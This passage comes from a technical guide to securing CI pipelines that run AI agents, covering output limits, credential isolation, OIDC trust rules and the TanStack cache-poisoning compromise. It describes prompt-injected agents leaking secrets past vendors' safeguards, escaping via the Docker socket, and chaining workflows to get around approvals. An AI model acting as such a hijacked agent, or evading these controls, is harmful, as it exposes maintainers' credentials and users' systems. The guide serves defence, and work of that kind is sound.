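The amount of data an agent can leak through its permitted outputs depends on their form. An agent that must choose one of eight labels can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per run. A private file of 1,000 bytes contains 8,000 bits, so leaking it this way would take about 2,700 runs. An agent that can open an issue could publish the whole file at once, because GitHub allows up to 65,000 characters in the issue's text. A triage workflow that only labels issues is therefore much safer than one that also replies, though it is less useful to the person who reported the bug.

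Even a label can do harm, because the agent could mark a genuine report of a security flaw as a duplicate and the maintainers might not look at it again. GitHub accepts this remaining risk in its specification, since fixed checks can't detect a plausible but wrong decision that stays within the limits.

Some outputs are much more powerful. Maintainers can let the agent's proposals start other workflows, push code to a pull request's branch or, in an experimental feature, merge the pull request. Each of these can create an arrow to another job on the pipeline map. Limiting the number of outputs doesn't remove that arrow, and a single merged change is enough to put malicious code into a release.

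Another output approves a workflow run that GitHub is holding for a maintainer's decision, so a hijacked agent could let a stranger's contribution run. According to GitHub's reference, the write job can publish or merge automatically unless the project adds a review requirement. This contradicts InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems*, which describes all changes as subject to approval before they take effect. Maintainers can make the write job wait for a named reviewer.

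### Components the design has to trust

GitHub names three containers that must work correctly: the firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway. The design also relies on the container software, the operating system's kernel and the virtual machine beneath them. If one of these has a serious flaw, the agent may be able to reach the credentials.

The gateway receives requests from an agent that may be hijacked, and it starts tool servers through the Docker socket, the interface that controls the machine's containers. Someone who took over the gateway could probably start a container with access to the whole machine, then use it to read the model key and remove the firewall's rules. The firewall's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine.

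A more ordinary weakness is the setup before the agent starts. The job installs tools on the machine itself, outside the agent's container, so a malicious dependency installed then can do anything it could do in any other job. A triage job has little reason to install the project's dependencies. If an agent needs them to run tests, installing them inside its container is safer, although the firewall then has to allow access to the package registry.

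Maintainers can also undo the protections. They can pass a secret to the agent, give its job direct write permission, disable the firewall or add jobs that process the agent's output. GitHub warns that these added jobs do not inherit all the checks. Somebody should therefore reread the compiled workflow after any change to the settings.

Little independent evidence exists on the design as a whole. GitLost tested a workflow with unusually wide read access and did not test the containers, so it provides little evidence of how hard they are to escape. Most of the public information about the isolation comes from GitHub's own descriptions.

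### Simpler arrangements

A small project may not want to operate this many parts, or may use a platform where GitHub's product isn't available. The simplest alternative is an agent with a read-only token and no shell. It reads the issue or the proposed change and returns a label or a written review, which a second job checks and posts. With no tool for running commands, the agent can't install packages or inspect other processes, but it also can't run tests, reproduce bugs or repair builds. The model key may remain on the same machine, so the file-reading tool should read only files in the repository.

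Many projects instead use the model providers' own components and rely on their privilege settings, which control who may start the agent, which tools it may use and which files it may touch. With the default author checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's components, the agent can't automatically review outside contributions, and restricting its tools prevents it from doing tasks that need them. Maintainers should also check whether the agent keeps administrator rights on the runner, since those rights can let it read a key even if the key is held in another process.

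Such settings have failed in practice. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the three large providers' own repositories. Anthropic's default workflow for Claude Code leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed each hole he reported, but he found another route each time. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving a trace in the logs.

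Meged tested Google's tool with the settings Google recommends for untrusted input and found that one configured restriction had no effect when the command ran. Google's advisory has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. With OpenAI's Codex, the problem occurred when several stages shared a working folder, because a later stage treated files from an earlier one as trustworthy. Running the stages on separate machines helps only if the project doesn't copy the whole folder between them.

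Meged blames the combination of decisions that are each reasonable alone. The software around the model approves a command because it looks harmless, then publishes the output because that is the default. GitLost combined reading and commenting in the same way. A project can't find such combinations by checking each setting separately, so the credentials have to be absent or very limited.

A third option is a broker, a service that keeps the long-lived credential and issues a narrow, short-lived one for each job. Identity federation, which GitHub supports for Anthropic's and Google's models, works this way, and the job uses an identity token instead of a stored model key. But the job then needs permission to request identity tokens. Maintainers must ensure that no package registry or cloud role accepts tokens from that workflow, or the agent's job could obtain far more than model access.

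A broker usually can't detect that an agent has been hijacked, so an attacker gets the same credentials the agent would normally receive and can use them until they expire. Brokers suit jobs whose access needs are known in advance. They rule out open-ended work across many repositories, and long tasks may outlast the credential unless the broker renews it.

Some brokers keep the credential and filter the agent's requests. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes a proxy that allows only chosen operations on chosen repositories. The filter must cover every way a request can identify a repository. A request through GraphQL, one of GitHub's programming interfaces, could bypass the restrictions until a patch fixed the flaw. The post also warns that an agent with permission to push code may reach the repository's secrets through GitHub Actions, even if the proxy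 filters everything else.

| Arrangement | Credentials the agent may be able to read | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent without a shell | Possibly the model key | Running tests, reproducing bugs, repairing builds |
| Provider's component with author check and fewer tools | Model key and job token, if a restriction fails | Automatic review of strangers' changes, tasks that need the removed tools |
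| Broker that issues credentials | A narrow credential until it expires | Open-ended work across repositories, tasks longer than the credential lasts |
| Proxy, gateway and separate write job | None by design, or a read-only token | Correcting its own changes after seeing their results in the same run |

The first arrangement, plus a small second job that accepts only a label from a fixed list, is probably enough for a project that only wants its issues labelled. An agent that runs strangers' code needs the stronger isolation of the last arrangement. In an ordinary workflow, maintainers have to build much of that isolation themselves. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's March roadmap for Actions included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

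## Moving deployment credentials to a later stage

A hijacked triage agent in the invented project no longer has a credential worth stealing, but the release job is still exposed. It builds the package and holds a publishing token, a signing identity and a deployment role. A build installs dependencies and runs scripts that other people wrote, so one malicious dependency can reach all three credentials even if the project uses no agent.

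Maintainers protect the deployment role by moving it to a job that runs none of this code. They must also stop any other job from obtaining the role by posing as the deploy job. To do this, they limit which jobs can use the production environment on GitHub and set a rule at the cloud provider for which jobs may have the role.

### Dividing the build from the deployment

The maintainers first give the build its own job, with a job token that can only read the repository. The build job uploads the finished package as an artifact. The release job starts on a fresh machine, downloads the package and delivers it.

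| Layout | Release credentials a malicious build dependency can reach |
|---|---|
| Release job builds the package | 3 |
| Separate job builds it, and the release job only passes it on | 0 |
| Separate job builds it, but the release job also runs it | 3 |

Projects can easily end up with the third layout by accident. A release job might start the new program briefly to see whether it works, or run a database script that comes with the package. Either way, the job runs the build job's output with access to the credentials. Projects can instead run the brief test in a separate job without credentials, and have the service update its own database when it starts.

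The zero in the table counts only credentials. The release job will still deliver a package that the dependency altered, and the production servers will run it with whatever access the service has. But the attacker can't use the deployment role for anything else, such as reading another service's data.

The deploy job also loads components from other repositories, such as the one that logs in to the cloud, and these run in the same job that holds the role. On 14 October, GitHub (2026) introduced a preview of lockfiles, which keep a workflow on the exact commits that the maintainers locked. GitHub said in its March roadmap that the lock will also cover components loaded by other components. Some projects that had pinned a Trivy component were affected because the pin didn't cover the components it loaded. Maintainers still have to review the code before they lock it.

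### Setting up the protected environment

If the deployment credential is a stored secret, the maintainers next move it from the repository to a protected environment. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a job receives an environment's secrets only if it names the environment and has passed the environment's rules. A hijacked step can't switch its own job to another environment, because GitHub reads the name from the workflow file before the job starts. The maintainers also have to delete the repository-level copy, since other jobs could still use it.

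The environment needs a branch restriction, because anyone who can push a branch can add a workflow that names the environment. The Gheist campaign added its workflows on new branches. Allowing only the main branch to use the environment blocks this method, unless the stolen token belongs to an administrator who can change the rule.

GitHub's "Protected branches only" setting lets every branch deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules. Naming the permitted branches avoids this problem.

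Even a correct branch rule lets some risky jobs through. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that since December 2025, GitHub has compared the rule with the reference a workflow runs from, rather than with the pull request's own branch, whose name the contributor chooses. An ordinary pull request runs from a temporary merge reference, so a rule for main excludes it. But pull_request_target jobs and agents that start when somebody opens an issue run from the default branch, so they pass. Maintainers should therefore search for every workflow that names the production environment, whatever starts it.

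For workflows that stopped working after the change, GitHub suggests adding the merge references to the permitted list. Doing this on a production environment would let pull request jobs use the deployment secret.

The last setting is who can approve a deployment. Maintainers can list up to six people or teams, and only one approval is needed. By default, the person who started a deployment can approve it, and administrators can bypass the rules. Maintainers should change both defaults. The ban on self-approval applies only to the person who started the deployment, so the author of a change can still approve its deployment if a colleague started it. A separate review before merging covers that case.

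These controls work only if the main branch is protected too. In an example from GitHub (2021), an invented company called MonaCorp lets only workflows on main use its production secret, and its automation team must approve any change to a deployment workflow before it reaches main. An attacker who can push to another branch can't use the secret unless that team approves the attacker's change.

GitHub offers required reviewers for private repositories only on its Enterprise plan. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* warns that if a public repository on the free plan is made private, GitHub ignores its environment secrets and protection rules. An environment also doesn't isolate the machine that runs the job, so an organisation that runs its own machines still needs a fresh one for the deploy job.

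### Exchanging an identity token for a role

An identity token removes the need to store a cloud password. GitHub fills the token with claims, which are facts about the run such as the repository and branch. The cloud provider checks these claims against the project's trust rule before it issues temporary credentials for the deployment role. A job needs the `id-token: write` permission to request a token, and the maintainers should grant it only to the deploy job.

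The lifetime of the temporary credentials matters mainly after a theft. Suppose a deployment takes ten minutes and the credentials last an hour, the default at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. If a hijacked step copies them two minutes after they were issued, the attacker can use them from any computer for another 58 minutes, 50 of them after the job has ended. A stored password would keep working until somebody revoked it.

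But a script can do a lot of damage in a few seconds. While the job runs, the hijacked step can use the role directly and request new tokens when the credentials expire. It can also give the attacker lasting access by changing a role, as the wfx-loot script did. The deployment role should therefore have no permission to create users or to change roles or trust rules. Maintainers can also shorten the session, to as little as 15 minutes on AWS, but a slow deployment may then fail halfway.

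### A correct trust rule and an over-broad one

Trust rules most often check the token's subject claim. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the default subject always includes the repository, along with the environment if the job uses one. Otherwise, it shows that a pull request started the run, or includes the branch or tag. It never includes both the environment and the branch, so a rule that checks only the default subject can't test both.

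AWS (2026) announced in February that trust rules can also check selected GitHub claims separately. GitHub's guide to AWS still says that AWS doesn't support custom claims, but the announcement is better evidence because AWS performs the check. The table compares two rules for the repository octo-repo.

| Claim | Correct rule | Over-broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Audience (the service the token is for) | `sts.amazonaws.com` | `sts.amazonaws.com` |
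| Subject | Exactly `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:environment:production` | Anything beginning with `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:` |
| Branch (`ref`) | Exactly `refs/heads/main` | Not checked |
| Workflow file (`job_workflow_ref`) | Exactly `octo-org/octo-repo/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@refs/heads/main` | Not checked |

GitHub documents the workflow-file claim for reusable workflows, which other workflows can call, so the correct rule assumes that the deploy job is in a reusable workflow. That file shouldn't accept a script or command as an input, because another workflow on main could then call it and run other code with access to the role.

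The next table shows which jobs could obtain the role, if each one has permission to request identity tokens.

| Job | Correct rule | Over-broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved deploy job on main | Yes | Yes |
| Triage agent started by a new issue | No | Yes |
| Test job for a pull request from a branch of the same repository | No | Yes |
| New workflow on a side branch, added with a stolen token | No | Yes |
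| Another workflow on main that uses the production environment | No | Yes |

The triage agent might legitimately need the permission, for example to use identity federation instead of a stored model API key. A new issue starts the agent's workflow from the default branch, so the token lists main as the branch. A rule that checked only the repository and branch would give the deployment role to an agent that reads strangers' text. The correct rule rejects the agent because its job doesn't use the production environment and is defined in a different workflow file.

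GitHub also includes a claim with the workflow's display name, but the name is a poor substitute for the file path because someone can give another workflow the same name.

According to *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS refuses to create or change a role for a recognised shared provider if the trust rule lacks a required check. For GitHub, AWS requires a check of the subject or the reusable workflow's path. The over-broad rule still passes because it checks the subject, though too loosely. GitHub includes a rule like this as an example in its guide to AWS, and states that it accepts any branch, pull request or environment in the repository.

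A mismatched environment name can undo the protection on GitHub's side, for example if the maintainers protect "production" but the trust rule names "prod". When a workflow refers to an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates it without any protection rules. Anyone who can edit a workflow could then create "prod" and get a token with the matching subject. The correct rule's other two checks would still reject a workflow on a side branch, but a rule based on the subject alone would accept it. The same can happen if an administrator deletes an environment and leaves the trust rule in place.

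Microsoft's *Migrate GitHub Actions federated credentials to immutable subjects* (2026) explains that Microsoft's cloud identifies a GitHub workflow by matching the subject in its token. GitHub lets administrators build a longer subject that contains the repository, the environment and the workflow file's path, which ends with the branch that the file came from. One exact match can then check all four. The new format applies to every job in the repository that requests a token, so administrators should add the matching rule at the cloud provider before they switch.

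### Repository names that change owners

The numbers in the example subject are permanent identifiers for the owner and repository. GitHub's older format contained only names, which owners can change or give up. GitHub (2026) explains that someone who took over an abandoned name could obtain tokens with the previous owner's subject, and any cloud role that still trusted that subject might accept them.

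BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes a flaw in GitHub's first fix. The format released in April joined the name and number with a hyphen, which organisation names can also contain. An attacker could therefore use an organisation whose plain name matched a victim's future name and number, but would have to wait for the victim to adopt the new format. GitHub disabled the feature after the researcher reported the problem, and it now joins the name and number with the @ sign, which GitHub names can't contain.

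Repositories created after 15 July 2026 use the new format automatically. Older ones keep the old format until someone opts them in, renames them or transfers them. An exact trust rule stops working when the format changes, and a maintainer in a hurry might replace it with a wildcard to get deployments running again. GitHub can show the new subject in advance, so maintainers can prepare an exact rule before a rename.

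### How platforms limit stored secrets

Projects that can't use identity tokens for every service still need stored secrets, and pipeline platforms have been adding ways to restrict them. In its March roadmap, GitHub announced secrets tied to a particular branch, environment or workflow file, so that a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive them. It aimed to release a public preview of these scoped secrets in three to six months. GitHub also planned to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. Protected environments already provide some of these restrictions, and organisations can define roles with separate permissions for managing secrets and environments (GitHub, 2025).

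Depot (2026), which launched its own pipeline service in May, can restrict a secret by environment, repository, branch and workflow file. Adding a different kind of condition narrows access, but adding another of the same kind widens it, so adding a second branch gives more jobs access to the secret. Buildkite (2026) added pipeline settings in September that can limit a secret by branch, build source, build creator, or the queue that supplies the build's machine. A condition on the creator doesn't help if an attacker has stolen that person's account.

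GitLab has close equivalents to GitHub's controls. Maintainers can limit a secret variable to protected branches and to one environment. On paid plans, they can also restrict who may deploy to a protected environment and require approvals. GitLab jobs can request identity tokens too, but the default subject names the project and branch, not the environment. AWS's February announcement listed Google, GitHub, CircleCI and Oracle but not GitLab, so the same separate checks may not be available to a GitLab project that deploys to AWS. If the AWS role's trust rule checks only the default subject, any job on the trusted branch can obtain the role. Moving the deployment to a separate GitLab project avoids this.

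### What an approver can judge

On GitHub's approval screen, an approver decides whether a waiting job may use an environment. The approver can open the commit and the logs first, but the screen doesn't require it. Someone who approves without reading them confirms only that a deployment was expected.

To judge a deployment, the approver needs to know which commit it comes from and what has changed since the last deployed commit, with changes to workflows and dependencies marked. Approval should come after the build, and the approver should see the package's cryptographic hash, so that the deploy job can refuse any other file. This check prevents anyone from swapping the package after approval, but it doesn't show that the build was free of tampering.

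A fixed script should collect this information in a job that the agent can't influence. An agent's summary is easier to read, but the agent may have written it after reading an attacker's instructions. For example, Claude was misled in the GitInject tests, and an approver who relied on its review would have missed the security flaw. Even an accurate summary of the source code doesn't show what a malicious dependency did to the package during the build.

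Frequent approvals also take a lot of time. A hypothetical team that deploys 20 times a day, 250 days a year, would have to approve 5,000 deployments. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 417 hours a year. Because nearly every deployment will be harmless, the team will probably start to approve them by habit.

Goel lists this problem, known as approval fatigue, among the costs of human approval, along with delay. The paper's experiment tested four other defences, so it did not measure how quickly approvers stop looking. Goel also points out that an agent may get around an approval by starting a chain of workflows that leads to a deployment. The approval therefore has to protect the credential itself, because otherwise a hijacked agent could start a different workflow that obtains the same role without a reviewer.

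In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker had three engineers' tokens and used one to approve the release, so even a rule requiring two different accounts would not have helped. An approval proves that someone controlled an authorised account, but that person may not have been its owner. Approvers should therefore keep tokens that can approve deployments out of their everyday tools, and the project should never make an account a reviewer if an agent can use it.

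Requiring fewer approvals can help keep them meaningful. Routine deployments could go ahead automatically if the code has passed review and the deployment workflow and dependencies are unchanged, while a person examines the rest. This makes the review before merging more important. GitHub is also previewing custom rules that let outside services such as Datadog or ServiceNow approve deployments. A monitoring service can check whether the current system is healthy, but that is little evidence that the new code is safe.

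A waiting period requires no attention from an approver. GitHub can delay a deployment by up to 30 days, and even a one-day delay would have outlasted the few hours the malicious Trivy release of 19 March was available. The wait helps only if somebody discovers the problem in time and cancels the deployment, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

### Where to put the deployment

Everything described so far can stay in the source code repository. Some organisations instead deploy from a separate repository, or leave deployment to a service that fetches approved releases itself.

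| Arrangement | Main cost | What the deployment role survives | What can still cause a malicious deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated job in the same repository | Maintaining the rules and reviewing deployments | A hijacked agent, test or build job without further access | A token that can change the main branch or the environment's rules |
| Separate deployment repository | A second repository and a way to announce releases to it | Also an administrator's token that works only on the source repository | A token for the whole organisation, or a malicious release that passes its checks |
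| Service that fetches releases | Running and securing a service with lasting cloud access | Also the takeover of any pipeline job | A malicious release that passes its checks, or takeover of the service |

If deployment runs from a separate repository, the cloud provider trusts only that repository's workflow. An attacker who takes over the source repository can't rewrite the workflow or remove its approver. But a new release in the source repository still has to trigger a deployment. If the source repository starts the deployment, it needs a token that works on the deployment repository, and the maintainers have to add this token to the inventory. The deployment repository can instead check for new releases on a schedule. This needs no such token, but it delays each deployment until the next check.

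The separation also depends on different people or accounts controlling the two repositories. LiteLLM's private release repository did not stop the October attack, because one of the stolen tokens belonged to an owner of the whole organisation.

A service that fetches releases keeps the deployment role out of the pipeline altogether. Argo CD and Flux, two open-source tools for Kubernetes, a system for running containers, work this way. The service runs near the production system, watches a repository for approved changes and applies them. A hijacked pipeline job may be able to offer the service a bad release, but the job holds no cloud credential for an attacker to steal. The organisation has to keep the service patched, and engineers have to look outside the pipeline to find out why a deployment failed.

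Some products use an outside service to start the deployment but still run it in GitHub Actions. Terrateam, for example, recommends an AWS rule that grants a role to one workflow file on any branch. With that condition alone, someone with write access could change the file on a side branch and obtain the role, so the rule also requires that Terrateam's own GitHub account started the run. The role is still present on the runner during the deployment, so this doesn't protect it from a malicious component in that job.

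For a single service with a few maintainers, the gated job is usually sensible because it needs no extra system. A separate repository is worth the extra work when many people can administer the source code but only a few should control production. A fetching service suits an organisation that already has staff to run it. The service should itself check that each release comes from an approved commit, because if it just installs the newest package, an attacker who can publish a package can also deploy it.

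## Protecting publishing and signing credentials

The invented project now builds its package in one job and deploys it from another, but some job still has to publish and sign the package. An attacker who gets that job's credentials can send malicious code to every user who updates. Many projects have replaced stored keys and passwords with credentials that expire within minutes. This gives an attacker less time to use stolen credentials, but a malicious program running inside the job that holds them may need only seconds.

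### Copying a key and getting it used

An attacker who copies a signing key can sign malicious files without further access to the project's systems. If the attacker can't read the key, they need continuing access to the system that holds it, because that system has to make each signature. In both cases the malicious file has a valid signature, so users' systems will accept it.

If an attacker steals a signing key, the project has to assume that the attacker has signed files nobody has seen yet. If the attacker only misused a signing system that records its signatures, the maintainers can search the record for files they never meant to sign and warn users about them. They may also be able to keep the key, so that users don't have to replace it.

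### What a hijacked step can do under each arrangement

A signing key or registry token is most useful to an attacker when it is stored as a pipeline secret, because a hijacked step in the same job can copy it and the attacker can then use it from anywhere. The malicious LiteLLM versions in March were published with a stolen token. A passphrase on the key adds little protection because the job needs the passphrase too. An expiry date helps somewhat, but a thief can publish a malicious version long before the seven-day limit that GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* announced for npm's granular access tokens.

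A project can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures internally and never releases the key. Cloud providers offer the same function as a signing service. The pipeline job logs in, sends the package's cryptographic hash and receives a signature. A hijacked step can't copy the key, but it can get a signature for any file by sending that file's hash, which doesn't reveal whether the file is malicious. The login needs as much protection as the key. If the job logs in with a stored password, a thief who copies the password can request signatures from another computer until somebody revokes it.

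Signing services can also record every request and limit how many signatures they issue. Suppose each release consists of four files and the service allows four signatures a day. If a hijacked step gets an extra file signed, the job will fail to sign one of the release files, which gives the maintainers a reason to check the record. An attacker who replaces one of the four files before the job signs it would stay within the limit.

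Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces the permanent signing key with temporary ones, so maintainers have no key to manage. The job creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the job's identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the workflow named in the token. The job signs the package, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. Anyone who checks the package can compare the workflow in the certificate with the one they expect. But a hijacked step in that job can also request an identity token and then sign any file as the project's workflow.

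In trusted publishing, the registry exchanges the same identity token for a temporary upload credential. A hijacked step in the publishing job can also get this credential and then publish any version of every package that trusts the workflow. That may be dozens of packages if the project releases them together.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked step can do during the job | What the attacker can do afterwards |
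|---|---|---|
| Stored key or registry token | Copy it, and sign or publish with it | Continue until the project revokes it |
| Key in hardware or a signing service | Get any file signed | Continue only if the job's login still works |
| Sigstore | Sign any file as the workflow | Continue for a few minutes at most |
| Trusted publishing | Publish any version of every package that trusts the workflow | Continue for a few minutes at most |

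The options in the later rows make cleanup easier but offer little protection while the attacker is in the job. Malicious releases also stay available until the project or the registry withdraws them.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The project used trusted publishing, and the attacker stole no npm token. TanStack's *Postmortem*, written the same day, gives a timeline in UTC.

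At about 10:49 on 11 May, the attacker opened a pull request on TanStack's Router repository, describing it as unfinished work on simplifying a build. The attacker had forked the repository the day before and renamed the fork so that a search of the project's forks would miss it. TanStack's normal test workflow used the pull_request trigger and waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. Two other workflows used pull_request_target, which doesn't require approval, so they started immediately.

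One of them fetched and built the stranger's code to measure how large the packages would be after the proposed change. At 11:11, the attacker added a malicious commit to the pull request, and the build ran it. At 11:29, GitHub saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry containing the attacker's files under the key that the release workflow would later look up. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request back to match the main branch, so it showed no changes, then closed it and deleted its branch.

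The measuring workflow already included precautions against such an attack. The build ran in a separate job with a read-only job token, and a comment in the file described that job as untrusted. But saving a cache uses a different, internal token, which the job token's permissions don't restrict. When TanStack published its account, it had not yet confirmed from the logs that this job had used the caching component. The cache rule that GitHub introduced the following month would now block this cache write.

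The poisoned cache stayed in place for almost eight hours. At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's programs during the build. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped the step that publishes packages, but the malware used an identity token to upload its own versions directly to npm. The first ones arrived at 19:20:39, eight seconds before the failed run ended. Another merge had started a second release run, which restored the same cache and produced a second set of uploads at 19:26:14.

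TanStack's release workflow file declared the permission to request an identity token because publishing required it. The permission wasn't limited to a single step, so the build tools, tests and clean-up code in the release job could all use it. TanStack writes in one place that the malware requested a token, and in another that it read one from the runner's memory. Any program in that job could have done either, so protecting the memory better would not have been enough. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) confirms that the uploads came through the project's legitimate trusted publishing setup and that the attacker hadn't modified the release workflow.

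The attacker got in because the measuring job executed their code directly, not through prompt injection. They gave the malicious commit the author name "claude" and an invented address, but they did not need to mislead a model. Khan's research on Cline showed that a hijacked agent could start the same chain of events if it can write to a release job's cache.

The malware collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials from computers that installed an affected version. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained, to publish infected versions of them, and it spread to more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected on the first day. The security firm Mandiant later examined Grafana's systems and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

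An outside researcher posted a public warning at about 19:50. TanStack says this was roughly 20 minutes after publication, although its timeline puts the first uploads half an hour before the warning. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm doesn't allow unpublishing a package that others depend on. They had to mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's security staff to remove them.

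TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests. Otherwise, the workflow would have continued to its own publishing step, and the malicious releases would have looked more normal. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack has since removed the pull_request_target trigger from its pipelines, turned off the caches, pinned the components it uses to fixed commits, and stopped accepting text messages as a second login factor.

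### What provenance could tell TanStack's users

The malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source and workflow run that produced a package. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that the attestations met Build Level 3 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for judging how well a build resists tampering. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign it, and Level 3 requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and from the signing material.

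SLSA (2026) also reports that the signatures were genuine, but it corrects the stated SLSA level. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 because it doesn't require the isolation that would have kept the poisoned cache out. The levels are easy to confuse, and the conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* notes that most teams that say "SLSA" mean Level 2.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch. A user who accepted only packages from that workflow would have accepted the malicious ones, because provenance shows where a build took place but not whether everything it used was clean. Inspecting the source code would not have found the malware either, because the merged changes were ordinary fixes and the malicious files came from the cache.

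Provenance is more useful against an attacker outside the pipeline. If a thief uploads a package with a stolen registry token, the package will lack an attestation from the project's workflow, and users who require an attestation can reject the package. The same check exposes an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't obtain provenance from the genuine repository. These checks protect only users whose tools perform them, and a project that publishes attestations still has to tell its users which workflow to expect.

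Provenance also helps little if an agent writes a malicious change and a maintainer merges it, because the release job will build the official source and every field of the attestation will be correct. The same would have been true if a maintainer had merged the security flaw that Claude let through in the GitInject tests.

SLSA's newest version includes a Source Track, which provides signed evidence of how a commit entered the repository. A user can require proof that the branch was protected and that the project's review rules applied. This requirement would stop an attacker who bypassed review, but it can't show whether the reviewers understood the change. The TanStack releases would also have passed this check because their source was clean.

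The run's outcome was a better warning sign, because a failed release workflow shouldn't publish anything. SLSA suggests an alarm for packages that appear during failed runs and estimates that it could have shortened TanStack's exposure by hours. That seems too optimistic for this attack, since the public warning came half an hour after the first uploads and much of the later delay came from removing the packages. The alarm would still have alerted the maintainers within minutes, and it is easy to set up. However, an attacker can avoid triggering it by not breaking the tests.

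### Keeping the signing material away from the build

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, states that at Level 3 the secret material used to authenticate provenance "MUST NOT be accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps" (SLSA, 2025). These steps are the commands a project chooses, including its compiler, its tests and the install scripts of its dependencies. Level 3 also requires that a build cannot poison a cache used by a later build.

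A platform can meet the signing requirement by dividing its work between a build environment and a control plane, the part of the platform that the project's commands can't change. The control plane starts a fresh machine for each build and records which source and settings it used. When the build finishes, the control plane receives the hash of the result, writes the attestation and signs it with a key that is never in the build environment.

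On GitHub, projects can get this separation by using a shared reusable workflow instead of writing their own signing job. Developers at Google and GitHub introduced such workflows in 2022. The signing job runs on its own machine, and Sigstore's certificate names the shared workflow file. A hijacked build job might be able to get its own certificate, but that certificate would name the project's workflow. Users can tell the two certificates apart by checking for the shared workflow's name.

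The project then has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. If an attacker can change it, every project that uses the latest version is at risk. Pinning the workflow to a fixed commit removes this danger but delays fixes.

A SLSA Level 3 attestation doesn't prove that a package is harmless, even if the build platform works perfectly. SLSA allows the build environment to supply the hash of the finished package, so malware in the build can submit the hash of a malicious file and receive a valid attestation for it. This adds little risk, because malware that controls the build could put the same code into the genuine package.

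The specification also protects the platform's signing secrets, but not every credential a project might add to its build. A project could use a Level 3 builder and still leave a registry token in the build job. Someone who stole the token could then publish a package without an attestation, and users who didn't check for one would install it. SLSA acknowledges that Level 3 doesn't prevent a producer from running a risky build. Level 3 would have blocked the attack on TanStack's release through the cache, but a malicious dependency that the build downloaded normally could still have altered the packages.

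### Signing a fixed result without running it

The invented project can combine these ideas by splitting the release into jobs with different permissions. The build job produces the package and calculates its hash. The test job downloads the package and runs it. The publishing job starts only if both succeed, and it treats the package as data.

| Job | Runs the project's code | Credentials | What a hijacked step can do |
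|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes | Read-only job token | Alter the package |
| Test | Yes | Read-only job token | Report that a bad package passed |
| Publish | No | Read-only job token, permission to request an identity token | Sign and publish anything |

The build job passes the package's hash to the publishing job as an output. The publishing job downloads the package, calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ. This prevents a hijacked test job from replacing the package after the build, because the test job can't change the build job's output or, in practice, make a different file with the same hash. The common SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, so the publishing job should reject a value in any other format before a script uses it.

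Once the hash is calculated, it ensures that everyone handles the same file. An approver can examine that file, the tests can run on it, and the signature will cover only that file. Like any checksum, the hash can't reveal tampering by the job that calculated it.

Before signing, the publishing job can also inspect the package without executing it, by checking the name and version, listing the files and comparing the dependencies with those of the previous release. The malicious TanStack packages contained a new optional dependency with a Git address and an undeclared 2.3-megabyte file. A simple comparison could have flagged both, though a more careful attacker could hide the code in an existing file. The inspection program should be small and well maintained, because a flaw in it could let a malicious package take over the job and its publishing rights.

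The upload command can accidentally undo the separation, because npm can run scripts defined in a package while preparing it for publication. According to npm's documentation, `npm stage publish`, the command for staging a release, packs the folder in which it runs. Maintainers should pass the finished archive to the upload command wherever it accepts one, and turn off scripts. The publishing job should also avoid caches and install only a pinned upload tool, since anything else it runs can use the same identity.

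The registry's trusted publishing rule should name the workflow file and a protected environment that only the publishing job uses. PyPI and npm support this. Without the environment, the registry would accept uploads from any job in that workflow file that can request an identity token, and a later edit might give that permission to the build job.

In this layout, the TanStack malware would have run in the build or test job, which cannot request an identity token, so it could not have uploaded anything directly. The tests failed, so the publishing job would not have started, and the attack would have released nothing. But if the malware had left the tests intact, it could have inserted itself into the package, and the publishing job would have signed the result. The build therefore also needs a clean machine and dependencies that no outsider's job can alter.

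The extra jobs slow each release and give maintainers more configuration to look after. A small project can save some of this work by leaving the tests in the build job, as long as that job can't publish. Keeping the publishing job separate is the most important part.

### Building the package twice

If a build is reproducible, the project can make tampering much harder by building the same commit on two independent systems and having the publishing job sign the package only if the hashes match. An attacker who poisons one system's cache will change only one hash, so the release will stop.

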